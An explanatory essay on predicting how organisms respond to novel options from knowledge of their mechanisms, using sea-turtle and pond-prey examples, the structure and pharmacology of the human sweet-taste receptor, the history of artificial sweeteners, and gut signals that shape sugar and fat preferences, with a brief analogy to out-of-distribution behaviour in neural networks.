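# Predicting responses to novel options from knowledge of the underlying mechanism

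## What an observer must know to predict a response to something new

Animals and people regularly respond to things that did not exist while natural selection was shaping their senses. A sea turtle hatchling that emerges near a lit road may crawl inland to a streetlight instead of down to the water, and can die there. A person who stirs saccharin into coffee enjoys the sweetness and comes to no obvious harm, although saccharin supplies none of the energy that sweetness used to indicate. Both responses come from senses that are working normally. Biologists can now explain them, but it is harder to know whether someone who understood the turtle's eye or the human tongue could have predicted them.

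A *novel option*, such as a streetlight or saccharin, is something an organism or system can respond to that was absent from the conditions that shaped it. The organism responds to it through a *cue*, a detectable property such as brightness or sweetness that it uses as a sign of something it needs or must avoid. The *mechanism* of a response is the chain of parts that produces it, from sensor through decision rule to action. A *mismatch* is a response that served an organism in its ancestral conditions but does not in new ones.

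Terminology varies between fields. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, wrote of "evolutionary traps", in which a cue no longer goes with its usual outcome, and research on non-human animals has kept that term. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, uses "mismatch" for the change in the environment, whether or not it causes harm. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats that cannot serve their function in a place without cats, but the mice are better off there. Whichever term is used, it helps to distinguish the response from its consequences. An observer can correctly predict that people will like saccharin without knowing whether it is good for them.

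### Rewards, behaviour and mechanism

An observer may know what selection favoured or, for an artificial system, what its training rewarded. Hatchlings that reached the sea left descendants, and those that wandered inland mostly did not. This knowledge explains a great deal about responses to familiar conditions but surprisingly little about responses to new ones. Sih, Ferrari and Harris (2011), in *Evolution and behavioural responses to human-induced rapid environmental change*, discuss the difficulty in terms of the reaction norm, the curve that relates each environment to the trait an organism shows in it. One option is to extend the curve in a straight line past the conditions the species has lived through. But they also cite an image from Ghalambor and co-workers, in which selection holds the curve taut like a string across past environments, and little besides the side effects of genes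 holds it in place outside them. Selection could not correct responses to conditions that never occurred, so Sih and colleagues turn to the animal's sensory and cognitive mechanisms.

The observer may also know how the organism behaves in familiar conditions. A naturalist who has watched a species for years can often predict its behavior quite accurately, as long as conditions resemble those of the past.

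Observers usually know least about the mechanism itself, meaning which receptors respond to what and how their signals combine. In *Neurobiology and changing ecosystems*, Michaiel and Bernard (2022) find that researchers increasingly describe how animals behave in human-altered environments but have barely explored the cells and circuits behind the behaviour. They conclude that neuroscience lacks a framework for predicting which nervous systems will cope.

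An observer can know all the rewards and how animals respond to everything familiar, and still be unable to predict how they will respond to something new. In an invented example, every predator in a pond is a large moving fish with a fishy smell, and everything harmless is small and lacks that smell. Some of the prey flee if they detect either cue, while others flee only if they detect both.

| What the prey meets | Large moving shape | Fish smell | Prey that need either cue | Prey that need both cues |
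|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native predator | yes | yes | flee | flee |
| Harmless pond life | no | no | stay | stay |
| New predatory fish that lies in wait | no | yes | flee | stay |
| Human swimmer | yes | no | flee | stay |

Before the newcomers arrive, the two sorts of prey behave identically and survive equally well, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching, and selection could not favour one over the other. Once the newcomers arrive, prey that respond to either cue alone waste effort on the swimmer, while prey that need both cues fail to flee the fish that eats them. Both kinds of error are common in nature. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists animals that under-avoid new predators and animals that over-avoid safe places.

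In real ponds, the history of selection offers a hint about which rule prey follow. Sih and colleagues reason that prey with a reliable last-second escape can wait for specific evidence of a threat, especially where food is scarce and hiding has serious drawbacks, whereas prey that rarely escape an attack should respond to general signs of danger. This makes one rule more likely than the other, but it does not establish which rule a given species has. An experimenter could find out by releasing fish smell into a tank that contains no fish. That stimulus is itself a novel option, and the prey's response to it would reveal the rule without any study of their nerves. Knowledge of a mechanism can therefore come from behaviour, as long as the experiment separates cues that always occur together in the wild.

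Climate change is now similarly separating two cues that birds use to time breeding. In a stable climate, days lengthen and temperatures rise together, so a bird that relies on day length and a bird that relies on temperature may both nest at the right time. As springs warm earlier, day length on a given date stays the same. Sih and colleagues expect birds that rely on day length to keep their old breeding dates and birds that use temperature, alone or with other cues, to shift theirs.

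### From the object to the action

Sih and colleagues divide behaviour into three stages: an animal encounters something, then detects, recognises and evaluates it, then responds. For the purpose of prediction it is useful to cut the middle stage more finely and to write the whole sequence as a composed function, in which each step takes the output of the previous step as its input:

R(x) = A(V(C(S(P(x)))))

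Here x is the new thing and R(x) is the response to it. P gives the physical properties of x, S the sensor output, C the combined signal, V the value or danger that the organism assigns to it, and A the action.

The physical properties include the wavelengths an object reflects, the molecules it sheds, its size and its speed. A physicist or chemist can usually measure them without knowing any biology. But the list has to cover what the animal can sense, which may differ from what people notice. So Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, advise conservationists to look beyond their own senses when they judge how novel something is.

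Sensors discard most of this information, which sometimes makes prediction easy. If a new object and a familiar one produce exactly the same sensor output, every later step receives the same input. An observer who has seen the response to the familiar object can predict the response to the new one without knowing anything about C, V or A. But exact matches are rare. When the match is only approximate, or when one sensor responds as usual and another does not, the response depends on the later steps.

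The two sorts of pond prey differ in their combining rule. Plant-eating insects are more complicated, since many choose their food by its blend of chemical attractants and deterrents. Sih and colleagues point out that an insect may not eat a plant that lacks the right blend, even though it could thrive on that plant. An observer who knew only what the insect can digest would predict the wrong response in that case.

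Valuation turns the combined signal into something that can govern a choice, often by comparing it with a threshold. Signal detection theory gives the best position for that threshold when safe and dangerous things produce overlapping signals. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, use the standard result, which in slightly simplified notation is:

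f(t | danger) / f(t | safe) = ((1 − p) / p) × (F / E)

An animal should flee from any signal stronger than the threshold t. The left side is the likelihood of a signal of strength t from something dangerous, divided by its likelihood from something safe. On the right side, p is the probability of danger before any signal arrives, F is what the animal loses by fleeing when it is safe, and E is what it gains by fleeing when it is in danger. The threshold rises as predators become rarer or as the animal loses more by fleeing when it is safe.

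The final step, from valuation to action, can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. Cofnas distinguishes changes that cause an organism to misrepresent its environment from changes that make its response ineffective even though it represents the environment correctly. The adders that Sih and colleagues describe seem to be an example of the second kind. They deal with toxic frogs by waiting for the poison to break down, but this fails with Australia's introduced cane toads, whose poison breaks down slowly.

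All the steps after P also depend on the organism's state: its energy reserves, temperature, mood and past experience. Trimmer and colleagues work this out for hunger. In their baseline model the probability of danger is 0.1, and signals from safe and dangerous things follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Putting those numbers into the formula gives

t = 1 + ½ ln(9F / E)

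Suppose a well-fed animal loses 1/27 as much from a false alarm as it gains from a justified escape, and a hungry animal loses 1/3 as much. Their thresholds for fleeing are then about 0.45 and 1.55. If a new object gives a signal of 1, halfway between safe and dangerous, the well-fed animal flees and the hungry one keeps eating. Both have the same eyes and follow the same rule, so an observer who knew everything about the species but nothing about an animal's last meal could at best give the odds that it would flee.

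An observer must also know how an animal's responses change its state over time. Trimmer and colleagues exposed their simulated population to harmless newcomers that look dangerous, such as ecotourists, and kept the animals' old thresholds. Deaths rose, even though the newcomers attacked no animals and no animal starved. Each needless retreat used up reserves, and animals with low reserves had to feed while real predators were present. Greggor and colleagues note that fear of unfamiliar things varies with species, temperament, age and experience. This fear may also fade with repeated exposure, so a prediction should specify how often the animal has already encountered the new thing.

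Besides knowing the organism, an observer must think of the new object. The function gives a response only for an x that somebody has put into it, so even a physiologist with perfect knowledge of S, C, V and A cannot predict the response to an object nobody has thought of. Michaiel and Bernard observe that human-made change raises scientific questions that nobody would have imagined decades ago. Even after an object exists, the people who know its physical properties may have no reason to talk to those who know the animal's senses.

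### Prediction, retrodiction and four verdicts

A *prediction* states a response before anyone has observed it. An explanation fitted afterwards is a *retrodiction*. Trimmer and colleagues complain that explanations of how animals respond to novel organisms are "typically constructed post hoc". In the pond example, a biologist can say that the prey need only one cue if they flee from the swimmer, or that they need two if they stay. Either account is plausible and may be true, but the observation that prompted it cannot also test it. Appeals to resemblance carry the same risk, because almost any new object resembles something in an animal's past if we look for a likeness after the animal has responded.

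Four verdicts cover the ways a response can relate to what people knew beforehand. A response was *foreseen* if somebody predicted it, and *foreseeable* if existing knowledge implied it but nobody predicted it. It was *mispredicted* if somebody predicted a different response, and *unforeseeable* if nothing known at the time implied it.

The verdict on any case depends on what researchers knew at the time. In the pond case, the response to the swimmer is unforeseeable until someone publishes an experiment that separates the two cues, using fish smell in an empty tank. It then becomes foreseeable, provided the result is clear and swimmers are a known possibility. "Foreseeable" is the easiest of the four verdicts to give too readily, because an implication tends to look obvious to someone who already knows the result. A fair test is whether the relevant steps of the chain were in print at the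 time, and whether the same facts would have supported the opposite response equally well.

AI researchers face the same question with neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through training rather than explicit design. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a network. Inputs like those in the training data are *in-distribution*, and inputs that differ from them in kind are *out-of-distribution*. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a network will meet in use, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes accurately predicting behaviour in new situations without understanding the internals as difficult, "arguably impossible". In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a close counterpart of the pond by training networks to classify strings of parentheses,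 using only examples on which two rules agree. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing marks, and the other also requires the marks to nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but not the second, so a network's perfect record on familiar strings does not reveal how it will classify this one.

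## The sweet-taste receptor and molecules that are not sugar

Saccharin and table sugar (sucrose) are very different molecules. Sucrose has two linked rings with several hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen), while saccharin has a flat pair of fused rings that contain sulphur and nitrogen. Both taste sweet because people detect almost everything sweet with a single receptor, and both molecules activate it. Later steps then receive much the same input from saccharin as from sugar, at least until learning from the gut has an effect. Most of the difficulty in predicting the response to a new sweetener is therefore in predicting one receptor's output from the molecule's physical properties. This should make sweeteners a favourable case for predicting responses from a mechanism.

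### How the receptor works

The receptor spans the outer membrane of taste cells and consists of two protein subunits, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3. Each subunit has a large two-lobed domain outside the cell, which biochemists call the Venus flytrap, followed by a short linker rich in the amino acid cysteine and seven helices that cross the membrane. When a sugar settles between the lobes of the TAS1R2 flytrap, they close on it. The linker passes this movement to the helices, which activate gustducin, a relay protein on the inner side of the membrane. The calcium level inside the cell then rises, and the cell signals to a taste nerve.

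Cornut, Belloir and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors*, review the evidence that this receptor accounts for nearly all sweet taste. Cultured cells that carry both subunits respond to all the compounds that people perceive as sweet. Mice that lack either subunit lose their sensitivity to sugars and artificial sweeteners, although they still respond somewhat to glucose, probably through another pathway.

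Until 2025 nobody had seen the whole human receptor, and researchers used models and the effects of altering single amino acids to infer where sweeteners bind. Three teams then imaged it by cryo-electron microscopy, which fires electrons at frozen molecules and combines the images into a three-dimensional structure. *The structure of human sweetness* (Juen Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University, May 2025) describes the receptor bound to sucralose and to aspartame. In June, ShanghaiTech University (2025) announced structures of the empty receptor and of the receptor bound to sucralose. In August, *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described it bound to sucralose and to advantame, a very strong sweetener derived from aspartame.

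Wang and colleagues found that, with sucralose, the flytrap of TAS1R2 closes in two stages, as the angle between its lobes falls from 112° to 105° and then to 103°. In the second stage, a loop of TAS1R2 pushes into the boundary with TAS1R3, and the lower lobes of the two subunits move about 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Altering amino acids in that loop weakened the receptor's response. The other two teams' structures match only the first stage, so the evidence for the second comes from only one group so far.

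Advantame looks very different from sucralose and makes partly different contacts in the pocket, yet it also closes the flytrap to 103°. Molecules with little overall resemblance can evidently bind in the pocket, provided they can hold the lobes together. None of the three teams captured a sugar in the pocket. Wang and colleagues infer how sugars bind from sucralose, which is sucrose with chlorine atoms in place of three hydroxyl groups.

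The flytrap of TAS1R2 is one of at least five binding sites. The table combines the lists in Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Molecular Dynamics Insights into TAS1R2 Transmembrane Domain Activation*, and Belloir, Jeannin and colleagues (2025), *TAS1R2/TAS1R3 Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms Affect Sweet Taste Receptor Activation by Sweeteners*.

| Binding site | Molecules that act there |
|---|---|
| TAS1R2 flytrap | sucrose, glucose, fructose, saccharin, aspartame, neotame, acesulfame K, sucralose, stevioside |
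| TAS1R3 flytrap | sucrose, glucose and sucralose (disputed) |
| TAS1R2 membrane helices | perillartine, S819 |
| TAS1R3 membrane helices | cyclamate, neohesperidin dihydrochalcone |
| Cysteine-rich linker, chiefly that of TAS1R3 | the plant proteins brazzein and thaumatin |

The dispute over the TAS1R3 flytrap arose because older binding experiments found sugars and sucralose in both flytraps, but the 2025 teams saw sucralose only in the TAS1R2 flytrap. Cornut and colleagues suggest that the TAS1R3 pocket may be too flexible, or too seldom occupied, to give a clear image.

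### Accidental discoveries and the theories of their time

Chemists found the best-known artificial sweeteners long before anyone identified the receptor. Constantine Fahlberg discovered saccharin in 1879 while studying coal tar at Johns Hopkins University. He went to supper without washing his hands, and his bread tasted "unspeakably sweet", by his own account, quoted in American Heritage.

Michael Sveda, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, was trying to make fever-reducing drugs when he discovered cyclamate. Roth and Lück, in *The Saccharin Saga*, trace the find to a cigarette he lit in the laboratory, and Quartz's *What happens when chemists don’t wash their hands* dates it to 1937. In 1965 James Schlatter was working on an ulcer drug when he licked his finger and tasted aspartame, as Czarnecka, Pilarz and colleagues (2021) recount in *Aspartame—True or False?*

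Acesulfame K was discovered only partly by accident. According to ChemistryViews, Karl Clauss, at the German company Hoechst, found a related sweet compound by chance in 1967, and removing one methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens) then produced the commercial sweetener. Sucralose followed in 1976. In the usual account, Shashikant Phadnis, who was working on chlorinated sugars in London, was asked to "test" a compound and misheard the word as "taste".

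Some of these stories have probably been embellished, but the general pattern is well supported. Brian Wang, a co-author of the Columbia structure paper, says in Columbia's *Scientists Map Tongue’s Sweet Sensor* that all of today's artificial sweeteners were either discovered by accident or based on molecules already known to taste sweet. In the accidental discoveries, chemists had made the compounds deliberately for other purposes and then tasted them by accident.

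Accidental tasting also favours strong sweeteners. A commenter on the LessWrong post *There is way too much serendipity*, who has laboratory experience, points out that a few micrograms spilt on the hands can leave hundreds of nanograms after washing. Such traces of a weakly sweet compound would go unnoticed, so the sweeteners found this way are a poor guide to how common sweetness is among molecules.

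When Fahlberg and Sveda made their discoveries, chemists knew many sweet substances but had no theory that could reliably predict which others would be sweet. In 1967 Robert Shallenberger and Terry Acree proposed a simple geometric rule. They argued that a sweet molecule has a hydrogen atom it can donate to a hydrogen bond and, about 3 ångströms away, an atom that can accept one. In their model, the receptor has a matching pair, so two hydrogen bonds form side by side.

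The rule explains only part of how saccharin's structure affects its taste. On the usual reading, saccharin's nitrogen donates one hydrogen bond and a nearby oxygen accepts the other. Banerjee and Preissner (2018), in *BitterSweetForest*, note that saccharin becomes tasteless if a methyl or ethyl group replaces its amino group, as the rule predicts. They also note that adding a chlorine or a methyl group at another position turns it bitter, even though the required pair is still there.

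The rule also cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, because any two atoms are equally far apart in both. Yet the two forms of an amino acid often taste different. D-tryptophan is sweet, while its mirror image, L-tryptophan, is not. In 1972 Lemont Kier added a third, water-repelling point of contact. A receptor that meets the molecule from only one side can distinguish the triangle formed by three points from its reflection. By 1991 Jean-Marie Tinti and Claude Nofre had a model with eight points.

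Each extra point rules out more molecules, but it also gives the modeller more freedom to fit the sweeteners already known. These models also described a single binding site. But cyclamate acts on the helices of TAS1R3 and aspartame on the flytrap domain of TAS1R2, so sweet molecules may have no pattern in common.

Around 2001, several groups identified the genes for the receptor by searching for genes active in mouse taste buds and linked to *Sac*, a region of the mouse genome that affects sensitivity to sweetness. Researchers could then put the human receptor into cultured cells and test molecules on it directly.

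### Which new molecules taste sweet

Tinti and Nofre's work led to neotame, which is aspartame with a bulky water-repelling group attached to its nitrogen. Aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as sucrose, and neotame about 10,000 times. Lugduname, a synthetic compound not permitted in food, reaches 230,000 times. Chemists developed both compounds without ever having seen the receptor.

But neotame's designers started from a molecule they already knew was sweet, and it is much easier to improve a known sweetener than to recognise a sweet molecule of an unfamiliar type. A success rate would also have to include the failures, and ChemistryViews reports that chemists prepared and tasted thousands of aspartame derivatives.

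Computer programs offer a broader test. Banerjee and Preissner trained one on 961 compounds of known taste and tested it on 241 others, 102 sweet and 139 bitter. The program correctly classified 91% of the sweet compounds and misclassified about 3% of the bitter ones as sweet. These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 94%, although Banerjee and Preissner report 96%.

Those figures do not tell a chemist how many new candidates will turn out to be sweet, because that also depends on how common sweetness is among the candidates. If a fraction p of them is sweet and the error rates stay the same, the share of the program's "sweet" calls that are correct is

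0.91p / (0.91p + 0.03(1 − p))

About 77% of the program's "sweet" predictions are correct when one candidate in ten is sweet, but only about 23% are when one in a hundred is. Real candidates are probably even harder to classify, because many have no taste and the program learned only from sweet and bitter compounds. It scored 0.85 at separating sweet compounds from tasteless ones, compared with 0.98 for sweet from bitter, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

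Banerjee and Preissner also ran the program on 325,508 natural compounds, and it labelled about 10% of them, more than 30,000, as sweet. Its high accuracy on the test set was measured on compounds that people had already tasted, so the new predictions still need to be checked by tasting.

Cell assays test whether a molecule activates the receptor, but not how it tastes to a person. Cornut and colleagues describe an experiment in which three of ten saponins, a class of plant compounds, activated the receptor at lower concentrations than sucralose did. These three are good candidates for sweeteners, but many saponins are also bitter or astringent.

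A cell assay can also give a rough forecast of how sweet a molecule will taste. In *A receptor-based assay to study the sweet and bitter tastes of sweeteners*, Belloir, Jeannin and colleagues (2024) measured the concentration at which each of ten compounds produces half of its maximum response. For sucrose it was 116 millimolar, though with a wide margin of error. Dividing this by another compound's figure gives an estimate of how many times sweeter than sucrose that compound should be, molecule for molecule.

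The calculation gives sucralose as about 1,500 times as sweet as sugar, compared with roughly 600 times in tasting. For neotame it gives about 51,000, compared with 10,000 in tasting, and for thaumatin about 9,700, compared with 100,000. The assay correctly shows that all three are far sweeter than sugar, but its estimates are off by factors of between two and ten, and it ranks neotame above thaumatin, although tasters find thaumatin sweeter.

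No rule based on the arrangement of atoms would identify every sweet substance. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, tastes sweet to people, although ordinary water does not. The two have almost the same shape and form the same kinds of hydrogen bond. Lactisole, which blocks the sweet receptor, suppresses the sweetness of heavy water, so the receptor is evidently involved.

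The 2025 structures have led to at least one testable prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest that sweeteners that keep the receptor in its second, looser stage for longer may taste sweeter. They present this as a hypothesis, and their data cover only two sweeteners, both of which reach that stage.

### Which species respond

A lack of response is easier to predict when the receptor is broken. Cats have a non-functional *Tas1r2* gene and, as Cornut and colleagues note, no preference for carbohydrates. An observer who knows this can predict that a cat will be indifferent to a new sweetener that acts only through this receptor, without knowing the sweetener's shape.

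Experimenters had noticed cats' indifference to sugar decades before Xia Li and colleagues described the broken gene in 2005. The gene was more useful for predicting the preferences of animals whose tastes were less familiar. In 2012 Peihua Jiang and colleagues reported that Asian small-clawed otters also have a defective version, whereas spectacled bears have an intact one. In taste tests, the otters showed no preference for sweet compounds and the bears preferred sugars, as expected from their genes.

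Hummingbirds show how the same reasoning can fail. They live largely on nectar, even though birds have no *Tas1r2* gene and might therefore be expected to be indifferent to sugar. They appear to detect sugar with a modified version of the receptor that other animals use for amino acids, which pairs TAS1R3 with TAS1R1 instead of TAS1R2. Cornut and colleagues describe experiments in which swapping parts of this receptor between chickens and hummingbirds shifted its response between amino acids and sugars. An animal that lacks the gene for one receptor may therefore still respond through another.

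Rodents have a working sweet receptor but show little interest in aspartame. In 2003 Grace Zhao, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice the human version of TAS1R2, and the mice then found aspartame attractive. The hybrid receptors that Wang and colleagues built fit this result. A receptor with human TAS1R2 and mouse TAS1R3 reached its half-maximum response to neotame, a close relative of aspartame, at 3.7 micromolar, compared with 2.7 for the fully human receptor. The relevant difference between the species therefore seems to lie in TAS1R2, where aspartame binds.

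Blockers also have different effects in different species. Lactisole suppresses sweetness in people but not in rats or mice, while gurmarin, a small plant protein, works in rodents but not in people. A search for sweeteners that tested compounds on mice would probably have missed aspartame.

### Bitter off-tastes and blends

A molecule that activates the sweet receptor may also activate some of the 25 human bitter receptors. In 2024 Belloir and colleagues tested nine sweeteners on all 25. Neotame, erythritol, thaumatin and rebaudioside M (a stevia compound) activated none of them, while the other five each activated at least one. The table compares the concentration that produces half the maximum response at the sweet receptor with the lowest such concentration at any bitter receptor. A high ratio of the bitter concentration to the sweet one suggests that the compound can taste sweet without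 tasting bitter.

| Sweetener | Sweet receptor (mM) | Most sensitive bitter receptor (mM) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acesulfame K | 0.41 | above 300 | above 700 |
| Sucralose | 0.078 | 3 | about 38 |
| Rebaudioside A (from stevia) | 0.056 | 0.925 | about 17 |
| Mogroside V (from monk fruit) | 0.023 | 0.253 | 11 |
| D-allulose (a rare sugar) | 442 | below 200 | below 0.5 |

The findings for sucralose and D-allulose match what tasters had already reported. In an earlier study, people noticed bitterness in sucralose only at high concentrations, the lowest of which was 12.6 millimolar. Tasters had also described a strong D-allulose solution (about 740 millimolar) as bitter.

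Acesulfame K does not fit nearly as well. Based on its ratio, it should be the least bitter of the five, but bitterness is a well-known drawback of it. Allen and colleagues found in 2013 that how bitter it tastes varies with people's versions of two bitter-receptor genes. Belloir and colleagues failed to reproduce an earlier finding that acesulfame K activates a second bitter receptor, and they suggest that a difference in the receptor's sequence may be responsible. A forecast from cells that carry one version of a receptor may not hold for people who carry another.

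Saccharin and cyclamate taste less bitter together than apart because, as cell assays have shown, cyclamate inhibits two bitter receptors that saccharin activates, and saccharin inhibits one that cyclamate activates. Manufacturers had been selling the mixture for decades before anyone discovered this, so the mechanism was used to explain a known effect rather than to predict it.

Belloir and colleagues tested six blends on the sweet receptor and found synergy in five, meaning that one sweetener made the receptor more sensitive to the other. For instance, adding 10 micromolar thaumatin cut the concentration of mogroside V needed for half the maximum response by about three quarters. The exception was the blend of rebaudioside M and mogroside V, which probably share a binding site. Belloir and colleagues propose that synergy requires the two sweeteners to bind to at least one different site.

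Part of the evidence for using this rule to predict which blends will work is circular. Nobody knew where erythritol or D-allulose binds, and Belloir and colleagues inferred from the blends' synergy that each uses a different site from its partner. The explanation for the blend of sucralose and acesulfame K has also become less certain. Both bind in the TAS1R2 flytrap, and the proposed difference was that sucralose also binds in TAS1R3, but the 2025 teams did not find it there.

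Tasting panels had already reported synergy for three of the five blends. One of these was rebaudioside A with thaumatin, but another panel had found that thaumatin reduced the blend's sweetness. Belloir and colleagues suggest that this panel used too much thaumatin, which is plausible but was not a prediction. The clearest predictions are for neotame with D-allulose and for mogroside V with thaumatin, whose synergy nobody had reported. Belloir and colleagues tested these two blends only on cells, and they say that people should taste the blends they recommend.

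### The verdict at each date

By 1879, people could have predicted that chemists would find more sweet substances other than sugar, even without understanding the receptor. The Romans knew that lead acetate, which is poisonous, tastes sweet, and by the nineteenth century people knew of many others.

No one could have foreseen that saccharin (1879), cyclamate (1937) or aspartame (1965) would be sweet. Acesulfame K appeared in the same year as Shallenberger and Acree's rule, and sucralose nine years later, but their sweetness was still unforeseeable because many tasteless and bitter molecules also satisfy the rule. Neotame's sweetness was foreseen in a narrower sense, since its designers started from a sweet molecule and had a model that suggested how to make it sweeter.

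From around 2001, the cloned receptor let researchers predict some responses, especially differences between species. As of December 2026, a chemist with the receptor's structure and a cell assay can make a good guess about whether a close relative of aspartame will taste sweet, and can be fairly confident that a cat will ignore it. For an unfamiliar type of molecule, the chemist can narrow the list of candidates but still needs someone to taste them.

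## How taste, fat and gut signals combine into food preferences

A molecule that activates the sweet receptor usually tastes good on the first sip, but whether an animal keeps choosing it depends partly on what happens after swallowing. Sensors in the small intestine send signals that arrive later than the taste and change how much the animal values that taste the next time. Fat complicates this further because people like sugar and fat best in combination, and only up to a point.

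A prediction about food preferences might concern what people or animals like at first taste, what they prefer once they have learned the food's effects, or what producers end up making. People who make such predictions often don't specify which of these they mean.

### Mice that cannot taste sweetness

Taste cells need an ion channel, TRPM5, to turn the sweet receptor's activity into a nerve signal. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice without this channel were not attracted to sucrose at first, but developed a strong preference for it after some experience drinking it. Sucrose also raised the mice's dopamine levels in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward.

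*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* (2013) describes a similar experiment with sucralose. On alternate days, mice without TRPM5 could drink sucrose on one side or sucralose on the other. Two control groups came to prefer the sucrose side, at 70% and 79%, where 50% would mean no preference. A third group, which also lacked the hypothalamic neurons that make melanin-concentrating hormone, stayed at 50%. These neurons therefore seem to help signal sugar's nutrient value, although only one of the two comparisons with the controls was significant at the 5% level.

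However, mice without TRPM5 may still taste some sugar. *Transient receptor potential (TRP) channels as drug targets for diseases*, a 2011 review, notes that glucose also has taste pathways that do not need the channel. Infusing glucose straight into the stomach or intestine avoids this problem, because the sugar never touches the tongue. Rodents learn to prefer a flavour paired with these infusions, according to *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, an October 2026 review.

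The length of a test also affects the result. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* (2024) reports that mice lacking either half of the sweet receptor ignore artificial sweeteners even in two-day tests, but still prefer sucrose and glucose, especially in long tests with strong solutions. Their preference is weaker than that of normal mice.

Gut signals can lead mice to prefer sugar, but taste still makes a large difference to how much they eat. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* (2015), experimenters offered female mice a high-fat diet and a chocolate ball rich in fat and sugar. Normal mice ate about 9 kilocalories a day of each. Mice without TRPM5 ate slightly more of the high-fat diet, 10 kilocalories, but only 3 kilocalories of the chocolate. Adding the chocolate raised the normal mice's total from 16 to 18 kilocalories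 but left the other group's at 13, so these mice needed working taste cells to overeat chocolate.

### How the gut separates sugar from sweetener

Normal mice, which can taste both sugar and sweetener, also come to treat them differently. *Learning of food preferences* describes a 2020 experiment in which Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice one bottle of glucose solution (600 millimolar, or about 11% sugar) and one of acesulfame K (30 millimolar). The mice drank similar amounts of each at first but strongly preferred the glucose by the end of the 48-hour test. An observer who knew only about the tongue would have predicted the similar intake at first but not the later preference for glucose.

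Tan's team traced the difference to a pathway that starts with SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into cells in the intestinal wall. The signal travels up the vagus nerve to the brainstem, where it excites a group of neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract. Glucose infused into the intestine activated these neurons, but acesulfame K did not. Cutting the vagus in the neck blocked the response. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (2021) reports that silencing either the vagal cells or the brainstem neurons stopped mice from learning to prefer sugar but left their innate attraction to sweetness intact.

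This pathway responds to the molecules SGLT1 carries, whether or not they supply energy. Tan's team also tested MDG, a modified glucose that SGLT1 carries but the body cannot burn. It activated the same neurons, and mice came to prefer it to acesulfame K much as they had preferred glucose. Fructose supplies energy but does not set off the vagal signal. Someone who knew which molecules SGLT1 carries could have predicted both results, whereas someone who knew only that selection had favoured animals that found energy would have expected the gut to respond to fructose but not to MDG.

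Later experiments traced more of the route from gut to brain. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022) identifies neuropod cells, which line the gut and form synapses with the vagus. When experimenters used light to excite these cells, mice drank more sucralose, and drugs that block the neurotransmitter glutamate prevented the increase. Blocking the gut hormone CCK did not affect the preference for sucrose. Each of these drug tests used only four mice. In *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) found that glucose in the intestine activates the frontal cortex through SGLT1, the vagus and dopamine.

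The evidence about the vagus is mixed. *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve below the diaphragm. Some of the signal may travel another way, perhaps from sensors in the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver. Someone who relied on the vagal pathway alone could predict what an intact mouse would prefer but might be wrong about one whose vagus had been cut.

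Fat has its own gut signal. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022), mice chose between acesulfame K and a 1.5% fat emulsion. They preferred the sweetener at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the fat bottle. They also switched to fat when the alternative was sugar with the same number of calories, so energy content cannot explain the change. Mice without SGLT1 lost the gut's sugar signal but kept the fat signal.

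It is less clear how far these findings apply to people. According to the 2026 review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, sweetness and nutrients can separately reinforce rodents' choices, but this does not establish how children choose food. A mouse with only two bottles to drink from can easily learn which effect follows each one. A person who takes saccharin in coffee with breakfast has a much harder time linking the sweetener to anything that happens in the gut.

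### Why more sugar and fat is not always better

People don't always prefer the most concentrated mixture of sugar and fat. In 1983 Adam Drewnowski and M. R. C. Greenwood asked normal-weight college students to rate mixtures of milk, cream and sugar. The students rated heavy cream (37% fat) with only 10% sugar highest, and liked it more than skim milk with the same amount of sugar.

Drewnowski, Brunzell and colleagues (1985), in *Sweet Tooth Reconsidered*, used 20 such mixtures, made from five dairy bases with between 0.1% and 52.6% fat and four levels of added sugar up to 20%. Volunteers rated each one from 1 to 9 for sweetness, fat, creaminess and pleasantness. Perceived sweetness rose steadily with sugar. For people of normal weight, it followed the formula

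sweetness = 2.27 + 4.19 log₁₀(S)

where S is the percentage of added sugar. This gives ratings of about 5.2, 6.5 and 7.7 for 5%, 10% and 20% sugar. Pleasantness did not follow the same course. It rose and then fell, with the turning point below 10% sugar. The tongue registers the sweetest mixture as the sweetest, and a later step in the chain makes it less attractive.

To find the best mixture, the researchers fitted a curved surface to the pleasantness ratings:

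H = a₀ + a₁s + a₂f + a₃s² + a₄f² + a₅sf

Here H is pleasantness, s and f are the logarithms of the sugar and fat percentages, and the a's are numbers chosen to fit the data. The squared terms allow liking to fall again after it has risen. The last term lets sugar and fat affect each other. If a₃ is negative, setting the slope with respect to s to zero gives the best sugar level for a given level of fat:

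s* = −(a₁ + a₅f) / (2a₃)

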